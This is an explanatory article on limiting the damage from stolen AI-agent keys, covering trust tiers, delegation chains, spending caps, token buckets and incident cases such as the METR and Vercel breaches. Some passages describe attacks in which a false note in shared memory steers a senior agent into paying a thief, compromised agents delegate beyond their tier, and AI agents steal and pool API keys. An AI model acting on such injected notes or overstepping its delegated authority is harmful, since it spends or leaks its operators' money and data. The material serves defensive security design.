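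The acceptance flaw was easier to fix. iTnews reports that Microsoft updated its software libraries so that enterprise systems would no longer accept tokens signed with a consumer key. Microsoft also launched a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative, which Joyce (2024) describes in *Cyber Safety Review Board* as part of its strategic response. Joyce, who sat on the Board, credits Microsoft with significant effort to clear out old technology. The Board was harsher in its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024), calling the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

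The purchasing company could make the same mistake with 100 separate keys if the ordering service accepted an order signed with any of them, without checking that the key belongs to the agent named in the order. A thief with one routine buyer's key could then order in the name of all 100 agents, and the exposure would be back to $109,000 a day.

Each credential should also work at only one service. If the invoice archive and the ordering service accept the same bearer token, an intruder at the archive can collect the tokens that agents present there and use them to place orders. A token valid only at the archive would fail at the ordering service. For signed requests, Ganesan's design prevents the same kind of reuse by naming the receiving service in each signature and using a different key for each service.

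Giving each tier its own issuer limits the damage if a thief steals a key used to create agents. If one key signs the certificates of both routine and senior buyers, a thief who steals it can create senior buyers. If the senior tier has its own issuer, and the ordering service accepts senior certificates only from that issuer, a thief with the routine issuer's key can create only routine buyers. InterSAGE instead relies on a registry whose root key signs the agents' identity cards. Zou and colleagues concede that a compromise of the registry would be catastrophic, though several organisations could each run their own.

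The service must also learn an agent's tier from somewhere the agent cannot write to, because a thief with a routine buyer's key could sign an order that reads "tier: senior". InterSAGE avoids this through the identity card, which has the form

card = Sign_registry(agent's identifier ‖ agent's public key ‖ *S*_max)

where ‖ joins the items together and *S*_max is the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. The thief can present the card but cannot change *S*_max without the registry's key.

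A signed card shows only the permissions the registry had approved when it signed the card. If the company demotes a senior buyer this morning, yesterday's card still contains the old permissions, so the service should also check whether the card is still valid. A service that stores the result to save time will keep applying the old tier until it checks again.

### Delegation that can only narrow authority

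Agents often create other agents for parts of a task, so a compromised T2 agent could get around the tiers by issuing a T1 certificate to a child agent that it controls. Zhou prevents this by having the service check the whole chain of certificates. The parent's certificate allows only T2, so the service refuses the child. The compromised agent cannot change its own certificate without the key of the issuer that signed it. The chain ends at a human or an organisation, whose key Zhou assumes nobody has stolen.

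For a child *c* of a parent *p*, Zhou's rule requires that

- tier(*c*) ≤ tier(*p*), where a higher tier means more authority,
- depth(*c*) < depth(*p*), where depth is the number of further generations allowed,
- models(*c*) ⊆ models(*p*), and
- rate(*c*) ≤ rate(*p*).

Because the inequality for depth is strict, a chain starting at depth 3 must end within three generations. InterSAGE similarly requires a child's permissions to be a subset of its parent's, *S*_child ⊆ *S*_parent. The child also cannot outlive its parent or belong to a different customer, and revoking the parent revokes every descendant.

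Like Ganesan's rule for mandates, neither rule limits the number of children. Suppose a routine buyer with a limit of $100 a day may delegate, and the ordering service counts each child's orders separately. A thief with the buyer's key could create 50 children, each with the full $100 limit. Every child would pass the test because its limit is no higher than the buyer's, but together the buyer and its children could order $5,100 a day.

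The parent's allowance therefore has to be divided among the children rather than copied to each. The ordering service can enforce this by adding up the orders of the parent and all its descendants and comparing the total with the parent's $100. The certificate chain identifies the descendants. InterSAGE already records this chain with each agent's computing use so that operators can assign the cost, and a service could count orders along the same chain.

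There is little evidence that these checks work. Zhou built a five-agent system with real calls to Claude models and ran seven attacks on it, including a child with no valid certificate chain and a delegation beyond the permitted depth. The system detected all seven and raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs. For the case in which a T2 agent issues a T1 certificate, Zhou ran only an automated test of the code, and cautions that such tests do not measure resistance to real attackers. Zhou also wrote both the attacks and the defences. Zou and colleagues present InterSAGE as a conceptual design and have published no tests of it.

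### Paths between tiers

Zhou also considers whether two compromised T3 agents could combine their certificates to reach T1. They can't, because the service evaluates each agent separately. Zhou concludes that a group of agents can access only what its members can access individually. This is true of access through certificates, but a thief may not need a senior buyer's certificate if a senior buyer will place the order for them.

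A thief can move between tiers most simply through shared secrets. If routine and senior buyers read the password to a supplier's website from the same file, a thief who takes over a routine buyer gets the same access to that site as one who takes over a senior buyer. The agents' own keys may leak in the same way. InterSAGE's lowest protection tier keeps the key in a file that only one user account can read. If the company runs all 100 agents under one account on the same server, every agent can read every other agent's key, and the 100 keys protect the company no better than one.

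Shared memory gives a thief a less obvious way to reach a more trusted agent. Suppose the buyers keep notes on suppliers in a common database, and a thief uses a routine buyer's key to add a false note that a large supplier has changed its bank details. A senior buyer reads the note and pays the thief. Zhou's certificate check would not detect this, because it covers the agent's tools and deliberately ignores changes in its memory. A separate log could help investigators trace where the note came from, but only afterwards. Zhou cites another team's dataset in which all 2,596 security attacks on an unprotected research assistant succeeded, some through text returned by tools.

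A routine buyer may also ask a senior buyer to place an order. Security engineers call a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. The risk also arises when the higher-tier agent starts the exchange. A T1 coordinator that assigns work to T2 agents has to read their replies, so a compromised T2 agent can write to an agent in the tier above without making a request.

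A reachability graph shows how far such paths extend. Draw a point for each agent and an arrow from agent *a* to agent *b* if somebody who controls *a* can make *b* act or obtain its key. The daily exposure from a theft at *a* is the sum of the caps of every agent that the thief can reach by following arrows, including *a* itself:

exposure(*a*) = Σ cap(*b*), over all *b* reachable from *a*.

With one key per agent and no arrows, this gives the earlier figures of $100 and $10,000. Now suppose one routine buyer can direct one senior buyer.

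| Paths | Theft from a routine buyer | Average over all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 a day | $1,090 a day |
| One routine buyer can direct one senior buyer | $10,100 a day for that buyer, $100 for the other 89 | $1,190 a day |
| As above, and the 90 routine buyers can steer each other through shared memory | $19,000 a day | $18,100 a day |

The single path barely changes the average but multiplies the exposure from that one routine buyer by 101. The company might overlook it because the other 89 routine buyers are as safe as before. With the shared memory added, a thief at any of the 90 can reach the connected buyer and, through it, the senior one. The average exposure is then the same as with one key per tier, although the company still manages 100 keys.

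These figures treat every path as certain to work. A senior buyer might refuse most suspicious requests, but the thief can keep trying. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Counting the path in full is safer unless something other than the model's judgement blocks it.

InterSAGE has one way to block it. When agents *A* and *B* start a session, its permissions are

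*S*_session = *S*_policy ∩ (*S*_max of *A* ∩ *S*_max of *B*),

where *S*_policy is whatever the agent receiving the request chooses to allow. A senior buyer that acts for a routine buyer can therefore do only what both are permitted to do. For amounts of money, the equivalent is the smaller of the two caps. If the ordering service also counts the order against the routine buyer's allowance, the path adds nothing to the $100.

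A routine buyer usually turns to a senior one for something it cannot do itself, so this protection removes much of the reason for asking. The operator may respond by widening the routine buyer's permissions. The rule also covers only the session. If the senior buyer remembers the false bank details and pays the supplier on its own initiative the next day, it uses its full authority. Zou and colleagues leave such misuse of legitimate permissions outside the scope of their design when prompt injection causes it.

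In April 2026 the hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach in which an attacker moved between accounts in this way. According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker first compromised Context.ai, a third-party AI tool that a Vercel employee used, and from there took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then, through it, the employee's Vercel account. The attacker then entered one of Vercel's internal environments and decrypted environment variables, the settings that programs read when they start, which often include passwords and keys. Nobody has reported the theft of an agent's signing key. The attacker started from the tool's permission to act on the employee's Google account.

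Trend Micro traces the compromise of Context.ai to password-stealing malware in about February 2026. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) quotes Vercel's estimate that the wider compromise may have affected hundreds of Context.ai users across many organisations. A reachability graph that covered only Vercel's own systems would have missed the point where the attacker started.

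One boundary that did hold was Vercel's protection for variables that customers mark as "sensitive", which it stores in a form that no one can read back. The Hacker News' *Vercel breach tied to Context AI hack* (2026) reports that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had accessed these variables. The attacker could enter the environment where they were stored, but the storage itself prevented them from being read.

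### What tiers cost

The Vercel breach shows how much trust tiers depend on correct classification. GitGuardian's *Vercel April 2026 incident* reports that Vercel confirmed some customers' credentials were compromised and asked customers to replace secrets stored in variables classed as non-sensitive. The tier for sensitive secrets worked, but many valid secrets had not been placed in it.

Assigning an agent to the wrong tier also creates risk. If the purchasing company puts five routine buyers in the senior tier by mistake, the total that all its agents can order rises by 5 × $9,900, from $109,000 to $158,500 a day. Putting a senior buyer in the routine tier lowers the total, but the agent then can't do its job. Its users may lend it another agent's key, which creates an unrecorded way to use that key.

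A correct classification can also become wrong if the agent's tools change. Zhou's scheme cancels an agent's access after any such change until someone approves the new set of tools. For an open-source tool, the certificate contains a fingerprint of the code. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description, such as the name and version, so the provider could change what the tool does without triggering a new approval.

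Separate keys and certificates need maintenance. Zhou estimates that ten tools with weekly updates require about 520 certificate operations a year and calls this negligible, because each takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. The computing time is negligible, but an employee may also have to approve the renewals. If each of the 100 buyers has its own ten tools, the total is 52,000 operations a year, or 5,200 if the company combines each agent's updates into one weekly renewal. Even then, an employee who has to approve 100 renewals a week will probably stop reading them.

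Zhou suggests automatic renewal and certificates that accept a range of versions, such as any version 2 of a search tool. Both save work by letting through some changes without review, which the certificate was meant to prevent. A company might reasonably accept this for routine buyers and keep individual approval for the ten senior ones.

Operators will also feel pressure to promote agents. If a routine buyer's cap blocks a $400 order that it needs to place this afternoon, promoting it to the senior tier solves the problem at once, and the extra exposure causes no loss unless someone steals the agent's key. Neither Zhou nor Zou and colleagues measured how often operators do this. Six such promotions would add 6 × $9,900 = $59,400 to the daily exposure. If those agents need only $500 a day, a middle tier with that cap would add 6 × $400 = $2,400.

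More tiers fit the agents' work more closely, but the company has to define more boundaries and has more chances to put an agent in the wrong tier. If a buying agent occasionally needs to place a large order, an employee can approve just that order and leave the agent in its tier. If the need lasts longer, the company can move the agent to a higher tier until a set date. If nobody remembers to renew the promotion, an order may be blocked, but the agent won't keep a $10,000 allowance that everyone has forgotten about.

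## Capping how much and how fast a key can act

Under a cap of $10,000 a day, a thief can order at most $10,000 or $20,000 of goods in one night, depending on when the ordering service restarts its count.

### Four ways to limit orders

With a per-action limit, the service refuses any single order above a set amount, such as $2,000 for the purchasing agent. This doesn't limit the total. The agent can legitimately place forty orders in a minute, and at that pace a thief could order $80,000 of goods in the first minute. The service therefore also needs a limit over time.

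A fixed daily window is the simplest limit over time. The service keeps a running total for each key, refuses any order that would take the total above a cap *D*, and resets the total to zero at midnight. If *D* is $5,000, a thief can order $5,000 of goods at 23:59 and another $5,000 at 00:01, taking 2*D* in two minutes without exceeding the cap. A theft that lasts *T* days can span up to ⌈*T*⌉ + 1 calendar dates, where ⌈*T*⌉ means *T* rounded up to a whole number, so the most a thief can take is (⌈*T*⌉ + 1) × *D*.

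A rolling window has no midnight reset for a thief to exploit. Before accepting an order, the service adds up the key's orders from the previous 24 hours and refuses the new one if it would take the total above *D*. No 24-hour period can then exceed *D*, and a theft lasting *T* days yields at most ⌈*T*⌉ × *D*. The service must store the time and amount of every order for a day, which at forty orders a minute means 57,600 entries for one agent. It can save space by storing hourly totals instead. To keep the total within *D*, it then counts the oldest hour in full even when part of that hour has left the window, so it refuses a few orders that an exact count would allow.

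The fourth method is the token bucket. The "tokens" here are units of allowance, not bearer tokens. Each key has a bucket that holds at most *B* dollars of allowance and refills at *r* dollars an hour. When an order arrives, the service does the following.

1. It adds *r* × (hours since the last order) to the level of the bucket, but never lets the level go above *B*.
2. If the order costs no more than the level, the service accepts it and subtracts the cost.
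3. Otherwise it refuses the order and leaves the level as it was.

The service has to store only two numbers for each key, the level and the time of the last update. The bound on the loss is also easy to derive. At the moment of the theft the bucket holds at most *B*. Over the next *T* hours the refill adds at most *rT*, and the level can never fall below zero. A thief can therefore take at most

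*B* + *rT*.

The thief reaches this bound if the bucket was full at the start and never fills up again. Suppose the company gives its purchasing agent a bucket with *B* = $500 and *r* = $50 an hour. After 6 hours a thief can have taken at most $500 + 6 × $50 = $800. After 21 days, or 504 hours, the maximum is $500 + 504 × $50 = $25,700.

A refill of $50 an hour comes to $1,200 a day, so the fair comparison is with daily caps of $1,200.

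| Time the thief has | Fixed daily window, $1,200 | Rolling 24-hour window, $1,200 | Token bucket, $500 and $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $2,400 | $1,200 | $500 |
| 6 hours | $2,400 | $1,200 | $800 |
| 24 hours | $2,400 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| 54 hours | $4,800 | $3,600 | $3,200 |
| 21 days | $26,400 | $25,200 | $25,700 |

A thief will usually get less than these worst-case amounts, because the genuine agent draws on the same allowance. Over three weeks the choice of method hardly matters, because the daily rate determines most of the total. It matters much more in the first hours, when the fixed window can let through nearly five times as much as the bucket.

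Thieves use scripts, so they can misuse a stolen key within seconds. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an operation that stole 53 fake Amazon cloud credentials from decoy servers over six days. The thief's script tried to use each credential on Amazon's service for renting AI models within ten seconds of stealing it. No employee revokes a key that quickly, so the company should assume it will lose the whole of *B* in any theft. Faster detection can reduce only the *rT* part, and in the example, each hour gained saves $50.

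A prepaid balance limits how much a thief can steal in total. If the company puts $500 in a wallet and tops it up by hand, a thief who copies the wallet's key can take only that $500, however long the theft goes unnoticed. After a leak in 2026 involving an AI agent called Owockibot, the small balance in the agent's wallet reportedly limited the loss. An automatic top-up would remove this protection because it would refill the wallet each time the thief emptied it.

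### Two thefts without a cap

The 21 days in the table are about as long as an attacker used METR's stolen API key. METR (2026) describes the theft, which took place in March 2026. The key belonged to METR's account for publicly available models, and a researcher had put it on a personal cloud server. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so the figure of about $600,000 is what they would have cost a paying customer. METR therefore had no budget to run out, and at the time keys like this one couldn't be given a spending limit.

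Set against the attacker's average of nearly $29,000 a day, a rolling daily cap enforced by the model's provider would have had these effects.

| Daily cap | Most the attacker could have used in 21 days | Share of $600,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $21,000 | 3.5% |
| $5,000 | $105,000 | 17.5% |
| $10,000 | $210,000 | 35% |
| $30,000 | About $600,000 | About 100%, unless the use was very uneven |

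METR might well have chosen a cap near the bottom of the table. Its evaluations of AI models legitimately use large volumes of text, which is one reason nobody noticed the theft. Staff were also used to odd and often spurious error messages about rate limits, and the internal dashboard did not show refused requests to all users. A cap high enough for METR's busiest evaluation could have let the attacker carry on undisturbed. A separate key for the researcher's own server, with a cap suited to the work there, would have been better.

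METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. An alert shortens the theft but does not cap the loss, which depends on how fast the thief spends before someone revokes the key. At the attacker's average pace of about $1,190 an hour, an alert at $5,000, with the key revoked 12 hours later, would have kept the loss to about $19,300. At ten times that pace, the loss would have been about $148,000.

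The second case involves a far smaller user. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $180 a month on AI services. They say somebody compromised their Google Cloud key on 11 or 12 February 2026 and used it to run Google's Gemini models. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) gives the bill as $82,314.44 for roughly two days of use.

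The developers usually spend $6 a day. With a cap of ten times that, $60 a day, the thief could have spent at most $180, even if the two days touched three calendar dates. The developers would hardly ever have noticed the cap in normal work. For a user with small and steady demand, almost any cap limits losses with little disruption.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, partly attributes the losses in such cases to "limitless scaling by default". With that default, an operator has no cap unless they set one. A thief may also be able to remove an existing cap if the stolen credential can change it. The security vendor Aviatrix describes attacks in which thieves used stolen tokens to enable more AI models and remove the billing limits.

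### Choosing the size of the cap

The purchasing company can work out its cap from a log of past orders. For any refill rate *r*, the smallest bucket that would have let every legitimate order through is

*B* = the maximum, over all periods from *s* to *t*, of [orders between *s* and *t* − *r* × (*t* − *s*)].

The company finds the period in which orders exceeded the refill by the most, and sets the bucket's depth to that excess. The log has to come from a time when nobody else was using the key, or the thief's orders will raise the cap.

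Suppose the agent steadily places $100 of orders an hour from nine to five on weekdays, each for about $25. Once a month, at five o'clock, a stock count leads to another $4,000 of orders within a few minutes. If the bucket refills at $100 an hour, the refill covers ordinary orders, and the bucket needs to hold $4,000 for the stock count. If it refills at $50 an hour, ordinary orders exceed the refill by $400 by the end of the day, so the bucket needs to hold $4,400.

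The worst-case loss is $4,000 + $100 × *T* with the faster refill and $4,400 + $50 × *T* with the slower one, and the two are equal when *T* is 8 hours. The faster refill is better if the company expects to stop a thief within 8 hours, but the slower one is better if a theft is likely to last longer. Over 54 hours, the worst-case loss is $9,400 with the faster refill and $7,100 with the slower one.

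Most of that bucket is needed only once a month, for the stock-count orders. The company could instead have an employee approve those orders as a batch, under a separate allowance that expires within the hour. Ordinary orders would then need a bucket of only about $400. Rounding up to $500 for margin gives the bucket from the first table and reduces the worst case over 54 hours from $7,100 to $3,200.

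With the smaller bucket, a $1,400 toner order needs approval too, because it won't fit into a $500 bucket however long the agent waits. If the toner order and the stock count each come up once a month and an approval takes $10 of an employee's time, the company spends $240 a year to reduce the loss from a 54-hour theft by $3,900. This expense is worthwhile if the yearly chance of such a theft is above about 6%.

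Making the bucket even smaller is not worth the cost. With *B* = $300, ordinary orders would empty it by about three in the afternoon. After that, the service would accept only $50 of orders an hour and would refuse about four orders a day. Approving these by hand would cost about $10,000 over 250 working days, while the smaller bucket would reduce the loss from a theft by another $200.

An employee who spends every afternoon approving $25 orders will stop reading them. Frequent refusals also make a stolen key harder to notice, because an unexpected refusal can be the first sign that a thief is using up the allowance. If the purchasing agent's cap normally leads to one refusal a month, four in a morning will stand out.

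Demand changes, so the company has to repeat the calculation from time to time. Before a busy season, it might raise the cap until a set date, rather than keep a cap high enough for December all year. Some designs adjust the cap automatically, based on a trust score that the agent earns.

### Counting things other than money

Cloudflare reports that in August 2025 an intruder used a stolen credential to enter its account at Salesforce, a service for managing customer relationships. A spending cap doesn't limit how much data a thief can read, so each service has to count whatever a thief could take from it or do through it.

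The purchasing company's invoice archive can cap the number of invoices a key retrieves. Suppose the archive holds 20,000 invoices and the agent looks up at most 50 a day to check prices. With a rolling cap of 50 invoices a day, a thief with 54 hours could copy 150. If the archive capped requests instead, and a broad search returned up to 1,000 invoices, the thief could copy the whole archive in 20 requests, well under a cap of 50. The archive can also count only distinct invoices. Reopening an invoice gives the agent no new information, so leaving repeats out of the count lets the company set a tighter cap without interrupting an agent that opens the same invoice many times a day.

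A cap on emails is weak if one email can go to 5,000 addresses, so the mail service should count recipients. A service that provides access to AI models can cap spending, but it doesn't know the price of a request until the model has finished its answer. It can set aside the request's maximum price before the model starts and give back the difference afterwards.

A recent attack on a customer of Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs for other companies, shows that the number of requests can be a very poor measure of harm. Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) warns that platforms such as ARTEX have become increasingly powerful tools for attacking exposed systems. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes ARTEX as an open-source program from July 2026 in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses in a target. Its stated purpose is security testing, but criminals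 also use it.

The Columbus Post, summarising Cloudflare's findings second-hand, reports that attackers obtained an API token valid for a whole account. The token was associated with a compromised system for building and deploying software, and had no rate limit or restriction on which internet addresses could use it. Investigators saw about 400 requests for database dumps (copies of a database's contents) within one hour. Cloudflare has not confirmed whether any of the requests returned data.

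Cloudflare has a general limit of 1,200 requests in five minutes, according to the documentation of OneCLI, a gateway through which agents use other companies' services. That allows 14,400 requests an hour, 36 times as many as the attackers needed for their 400 dumps. A limit that high may keep a provider's servers from overloading, but it does little to protect a customer whose token has been stolen. A separate cap of one or two dumps a day would have blocked nearly all of the attackers' dumps.

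### Actions that do all their harm at once

If a single action can do all the harm, a daily cap on that action gives no protection unless the cap is zero. Examples include dumping a whole database, reading a master secret such as the password that unlocks all the company's other passwords, and publishing a software package. The Shai-Hulud worm needed to publish only one malicious version of a package to reach everyone who installed it, so a registry with a cap of one release a day would have let it through.

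The receiving service can require approval for these actions from someone who does not use the agent's key. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a version of this in the MCP server that agents use to manage Cloudflare accounts. A user can connect an agent with the fewest possible permissions. If the agent later tries an action that needs another permission, the server refuses and names the missing permission, and the agent's software asks the user to approve it.

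The account keeps any permission the user grants. After the user lets the agent publish once, the agent can publish again without asking, and a thief who later copies its credential presumably can too. In Ganesan's stricter design, each approval covers a single action. This suits packages and master secrets, which an agent rarely needs to touch.

A delay is an alternative when nobody is available to approve. A package registry could accept a release, hold it for 24 hours, and notify the package's owner at an address that the publishing key cannot change. The owner can then cancel the release if nobody on the team made it. The delay works only if it is longer than the owner takes to read the notice, so 24 hours may be too short over a weekend.

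Delays also slow urgent repairs. When a developer has just fixed a serious security flaw, a day's delay gives attackers another day to exploit the old version. The registry could let a second person waive the delay with a separate key. The service can wait an hour before revealing a master secret, but cancelling helps only during that hour. After that, the company has to change the secret and everything it protects.

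A per-action limit helps where the harm grows with the size of the action. If a thief could otherwise transfer $100,000 at once, a limit of $2,000 per transfer and $5,000 per day reduces the loss to at most $5,000 a day. A package release can't be made smaller in the same way, unless the registry first offers it to a small group of users and watches for complaints.

### Which actions belong to the same count

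A cap works only if the service counts requests by something the thief cannot change. In each run, the scanning operation that hrbrmstr observed used between 43 and 473 false names, posing as various web crawlers and browsers so that rules about any one kind of visitor would miss it. A separate limit for each name would have restarted whenever the name changed. The service can count signed requests by the public key that verifies the signature, because a thief who signs with a different key no longer passes as the agent.

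In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) tested how much this choice matters. The protocol is a single-author draft standard from April 2026, and the results come from Fernandez's own tests. Its checkpoint scores the risk of each action an agent proposes, based on the action itself and the agent's recent history, and then approves the action, refers it for review or refuses it.

In one experiment, an agent submitted 500 requests for financial transfers, each valid by itself. A stateless engine, which keeps no record of earlier requests, approved all 500. A history-aware engine with the same scoring approved two. It began to refer requests for review after three actions and refused them after 11.

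The large gap follows almost directly from the set-up. An engine without a record of past transfers cannot count them, and a plain cap of two transfers would have produced the same two approvals. The experiment also doesn't distinguish theft from heavy legitimate use. If the 500 transfers were the company's monthly payments to suppliers, the history-aware engine would have stopped 498 legitimate payments.

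Fernandez found a related fault in an earlier version of the scoring, which counted all of an agent's activity together. Many harmless operations in one context could raise the agent's risk score in an unrelated, more valuable one, where the checkpoint then refused valid requests. For the purchasing agent, a morning of rapid stock lookups might block a payment in the afternoon. The next version counts activity separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. In Fernandez's tests, this removed the false denials, and repeated actions within one context still led to refusal at the same threshold.

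However, separate counts can let a thief place more orders. If each of the company's 60 suppliers counts as a separate resource and the thief gets two approvals for each, the thief can place 120 orders. The company can avoid this by applying two caps at once, a tight one for each supplier and a looser one for the agent as a whole. The agent-wide cap is simple for money, because dollars spent with different suppliers can be added together. Stock lookups and payments should not share a count, because their combined total would not be meaningful.

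An adversary who knows the rules can also keep every request within them, and misuse at that pace is hard to notice.

### Caps for all the agents of one owner

Fernandez also tested several agents acting together on one resource. Each agent received two approvals before the protocol intervened, so *N* agents together obtained 2*N*. Fernandez counts this as a success because coordinating got the agents no more than their separate allowances, but an owner with 100 agents would still get 200 approvals.

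Token bucket limits add up in the same way. A thief with *N* keys can take *N* × (*B* + *rT*), so ten keys with the $500 bucket allow a theft of $8,000 in 6 hours. Thieves do collect many keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's findings about a campaign in the autumn of 2026. The attackers' AI agents took keys from exposed AI applications, checked that they worked and added them to a shared pool, which the attackers used to pay for the language models that searched for more keys.

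An aggregate cap limits the total across all of one owner's keys. The purchasing company's 90 routine buyers and ten senior buyers may together order up to $109,000 a day, but they would never all reach their caps on the same day. If the company has never ordered more than $30,000 in a day, it could set an aggregate cap of $40,000. A thief who stole all 100 keys could then order at most $40,000 a day instead of $109,000.

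The company still needs individual caps alongside the aggregate one, because without them a thief with one routine buyer's key could spend the whole $40,000. A thief who holds four senior keys can still use up the total early in the day and leave the other 96 agents unable to order anything. The company can guard against this by setting a $31,000 subtotal for the senior buyers, which reserves $9,000 for the routine ones, enough for each of them to reach its own cap.

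The ordering service should look up each agent's owner in its own register of public keys, not in the request. If the keys in a pool like the one Amazon found come from many victims, no single owner's aggregate cap can limit the whole pool. Only the model provider sees the combined use, which may look like ordinary traffic from many customers.

### Keeping one count on many servers

A large ordering service runs on many servers, which can let a thief exceed a cap. Suppose the purchasing agent has a daily cap of $5,000 and has already ordered $4,000. A thief sends twenty orders of $1,000 at the same instant, and each goes to a different server. Every server reads the total as $4,000, calculates that one more order would bring it to $5,000, and accepts the order, so the total reaches $24,000. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which operation finishes first.

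The server can prevent this by checking and updating the total in a single step that no other request can interrupt. It instructs the database to add $1,000 to the total only if the result stays within $5,000. The database runs these instructions one at a time, so the first order succeeds and the other nineteen fail. Fernandez's protocol evaluates each request before updating the record, which is safe only if nothing can evaluate a second request from the same agent in between.

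Some services keep a separate counter on each server because checking a shared one takes longer. If each of *k* servers enforces the full cap *D*, a thief who spreads orders across them can spend *k* × *D*. With twenty servers, a $5,000 cap lets the thief spend $100,000. Giving each server an equal $250 share restores the $5,000 limit, but each server then refuses legitimate orders that would take its own total above $250, and none could accept the $1,400 toner order.

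A service can also let each server draw on a central allowance. A server takes, say, $500 at a time, accepts orders against it without checking the central counter again, and returns for more when it runs out. The counter subtracts the $500 as soon as the server takes it, so the total can never exceed the cap. But one server may hold unused allowance while another is refusing orders.

Fernandez's measurements give an idea of how much a shared counter slows a service. With the history in the computer's own memory, the reference software handled about 920,000 requests a second. When Fernandez added a delay of 5 milliseconds to each access to the history, as a slow database might, this fell to 470. That would be too slow for a service that counts every click on a popular website. But the purchasing agent places forty orders in a busy minute, and even all 100 of the company's agents at that pace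 would send only about 67 orders a second. The ordering service can therefore keep a proper shared count for one such company, though a service with thousands of such customers would have to spread them over several databases.

The company must also decide what the servers should do when the counter is unreachable. If they accept orders without a count, a thief can remove the cap by overloading the counter. If they refuse all orders, the same overload stops the company's purchasing. A reasonable compromise is to let each server accept orders up to a small fixed total, such as $100, until the counter is back. With twenty servers, this adds at most $2,000 to the possible loss per outage, though the total grows if the thief can cause repeated outages.

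Services run by different companies usually can't share a counter. If the purchasing agent uses three ordering services, each with a cap of $5,000 a day, a thief with a key that all three accept can order $15,000 of goods a day. The company can still cap the total at a point that all the money passes through, such as the bank account or card that pays for the orders. The bank needs to check the limit before it commits to a payment, since a supplier who has already shipped the goods will still expect to be paid. Records and messages have no such common point, so if three archives each let an agent read 50 invoices a day, the company has to assume a thief can read 150 a day.

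## Limits that follow an earned trust score

The purchasing company sets each of its caps by hand and has to revise them when demand changes. In some designs, an agent instead starts with a small cap, which grows with the score a service gives its conduct. This helps a shop that has never dealt with the agent and has no other basis for a limit. But a thief who copies the key of an old, well-behaved agent immediately gets a large cap.

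*Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) gives the rules and dollar amounts for such a scheme. It is an Internet-Draft, a document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many internet standards. Sharif submitted it for one company, CyberSecAI. The IETF lists the first version, from March 2026, as an individual submission with no stream, meaning no IETF group had adopted it. The second version, from August, sets the same limits. Sharif offers a reference implementation but reports no tests of the scoring.

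### From score to cap

A "trust authority" keeps each agent's public key, scores the agent and counts its spending. When the agent wants to buy something, the shop sends it a random challenge, the agent signs the challenge, and the authority verifies the signature and returns the agent's score and limits. The score has five parts, each from 0 to 100:

- code attestation, which records whether the agent's code matches its declared specification,
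- the share of past transactions without an anomaly, dispute or reversal,
- the consistency of the agent's amounts, recipients and timing,
- the time the agent has been registered and active, and
- its history of anomalies, where fewer anomalies give a higher number.

By default the five parts have equal weight, so

score = average of the five parts + bonus − dormancy penalty,

kept between 0 and 100. Each successful transaction adds 0.5 to the bonus, which can range from −30 to +30. Suppose the purchasing agent's parts are 100, 90, 60, 10 and 40, an average of 60. It places about 32 ordinary orders a day, so it earns the full bonus in less than two days and reaches a score of 90.

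The last column of the table shows the most a thief could spend in 21 days, about as long as METR's attacker used the stolen API key.

| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per rolling 24 hours | Wait before promotion to this level | 21 days at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | – | $0 |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | None | $1,050 |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 7 days at L1 | $10,500 |
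| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 14 days at L2 | $105,000 |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 30 days at L3 | $4,200,000 |

The waits add up to 51 days, although Sharif writes that an attacker would need at least 60 to reach L4. The purchasing agent's score of 90 qualifies it for L4, but it stays at L3 until it has spent 30 days there.

The score drops by 2 points for an attempt to exceed a limit, by 5 for an anomaly, and by 20 for three or more anomalies at once. An anomaly is a payment of more than five times the agent's average, more than ten payments within 60 seconds, or a payment outside the agent's usual hours. A payment to a new recipient gets only an informational flag. Three payments within an hour that each exceed 85% of the per-payment limit count as "probing", which lowers the score by 15 points and leads to an immediate block.

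These rules suit the purchasing agent poorly. Every month it places forty orders in a minute after a stock count, which the rules treat as an anomaly. Its occasional $1,400 toner order exceeds the L3 limit for one payment, so it can place that order only at L4. The draft has no level in between, and the daily cap rises from $5,000 at L3 to $200,000 at L4. That is a fortyfold increase, whereas L2 and L3 each allow ten times as much as the level below.

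### A theft at L3 and at L4

Sharif describes an attacker who has stolen an agent's signing key and API key. The attacker passes the identity check, because the signature is genuine, and buys as much as the limits allow until the developer notices and revokes the agent. Sharif estimates the loss "before likely detection" at one day's cap, which is $5,000 at L3 and $200,000 at L4.

These figures assume that someone discovers the theft within a day, but Sharif gives no evidence for that. They also assume that the thief imitates the agent perfectly, which would leave the anomaly rules with nothing to detect however long the theft lasted. Over 21 undetected days, the losses are $105,000 and $4.2 million.

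The thief can easily place orders that pass for the purchasing agent's. The agent's average order is $25, so orders of up to $125 don't count as anomalies. By placing 40 orders of $125 during office hours, at ten a minute, the thief can use up the L3 cap in about four minutes. The consistency part of the score might fall, but the draft has no formula for it.

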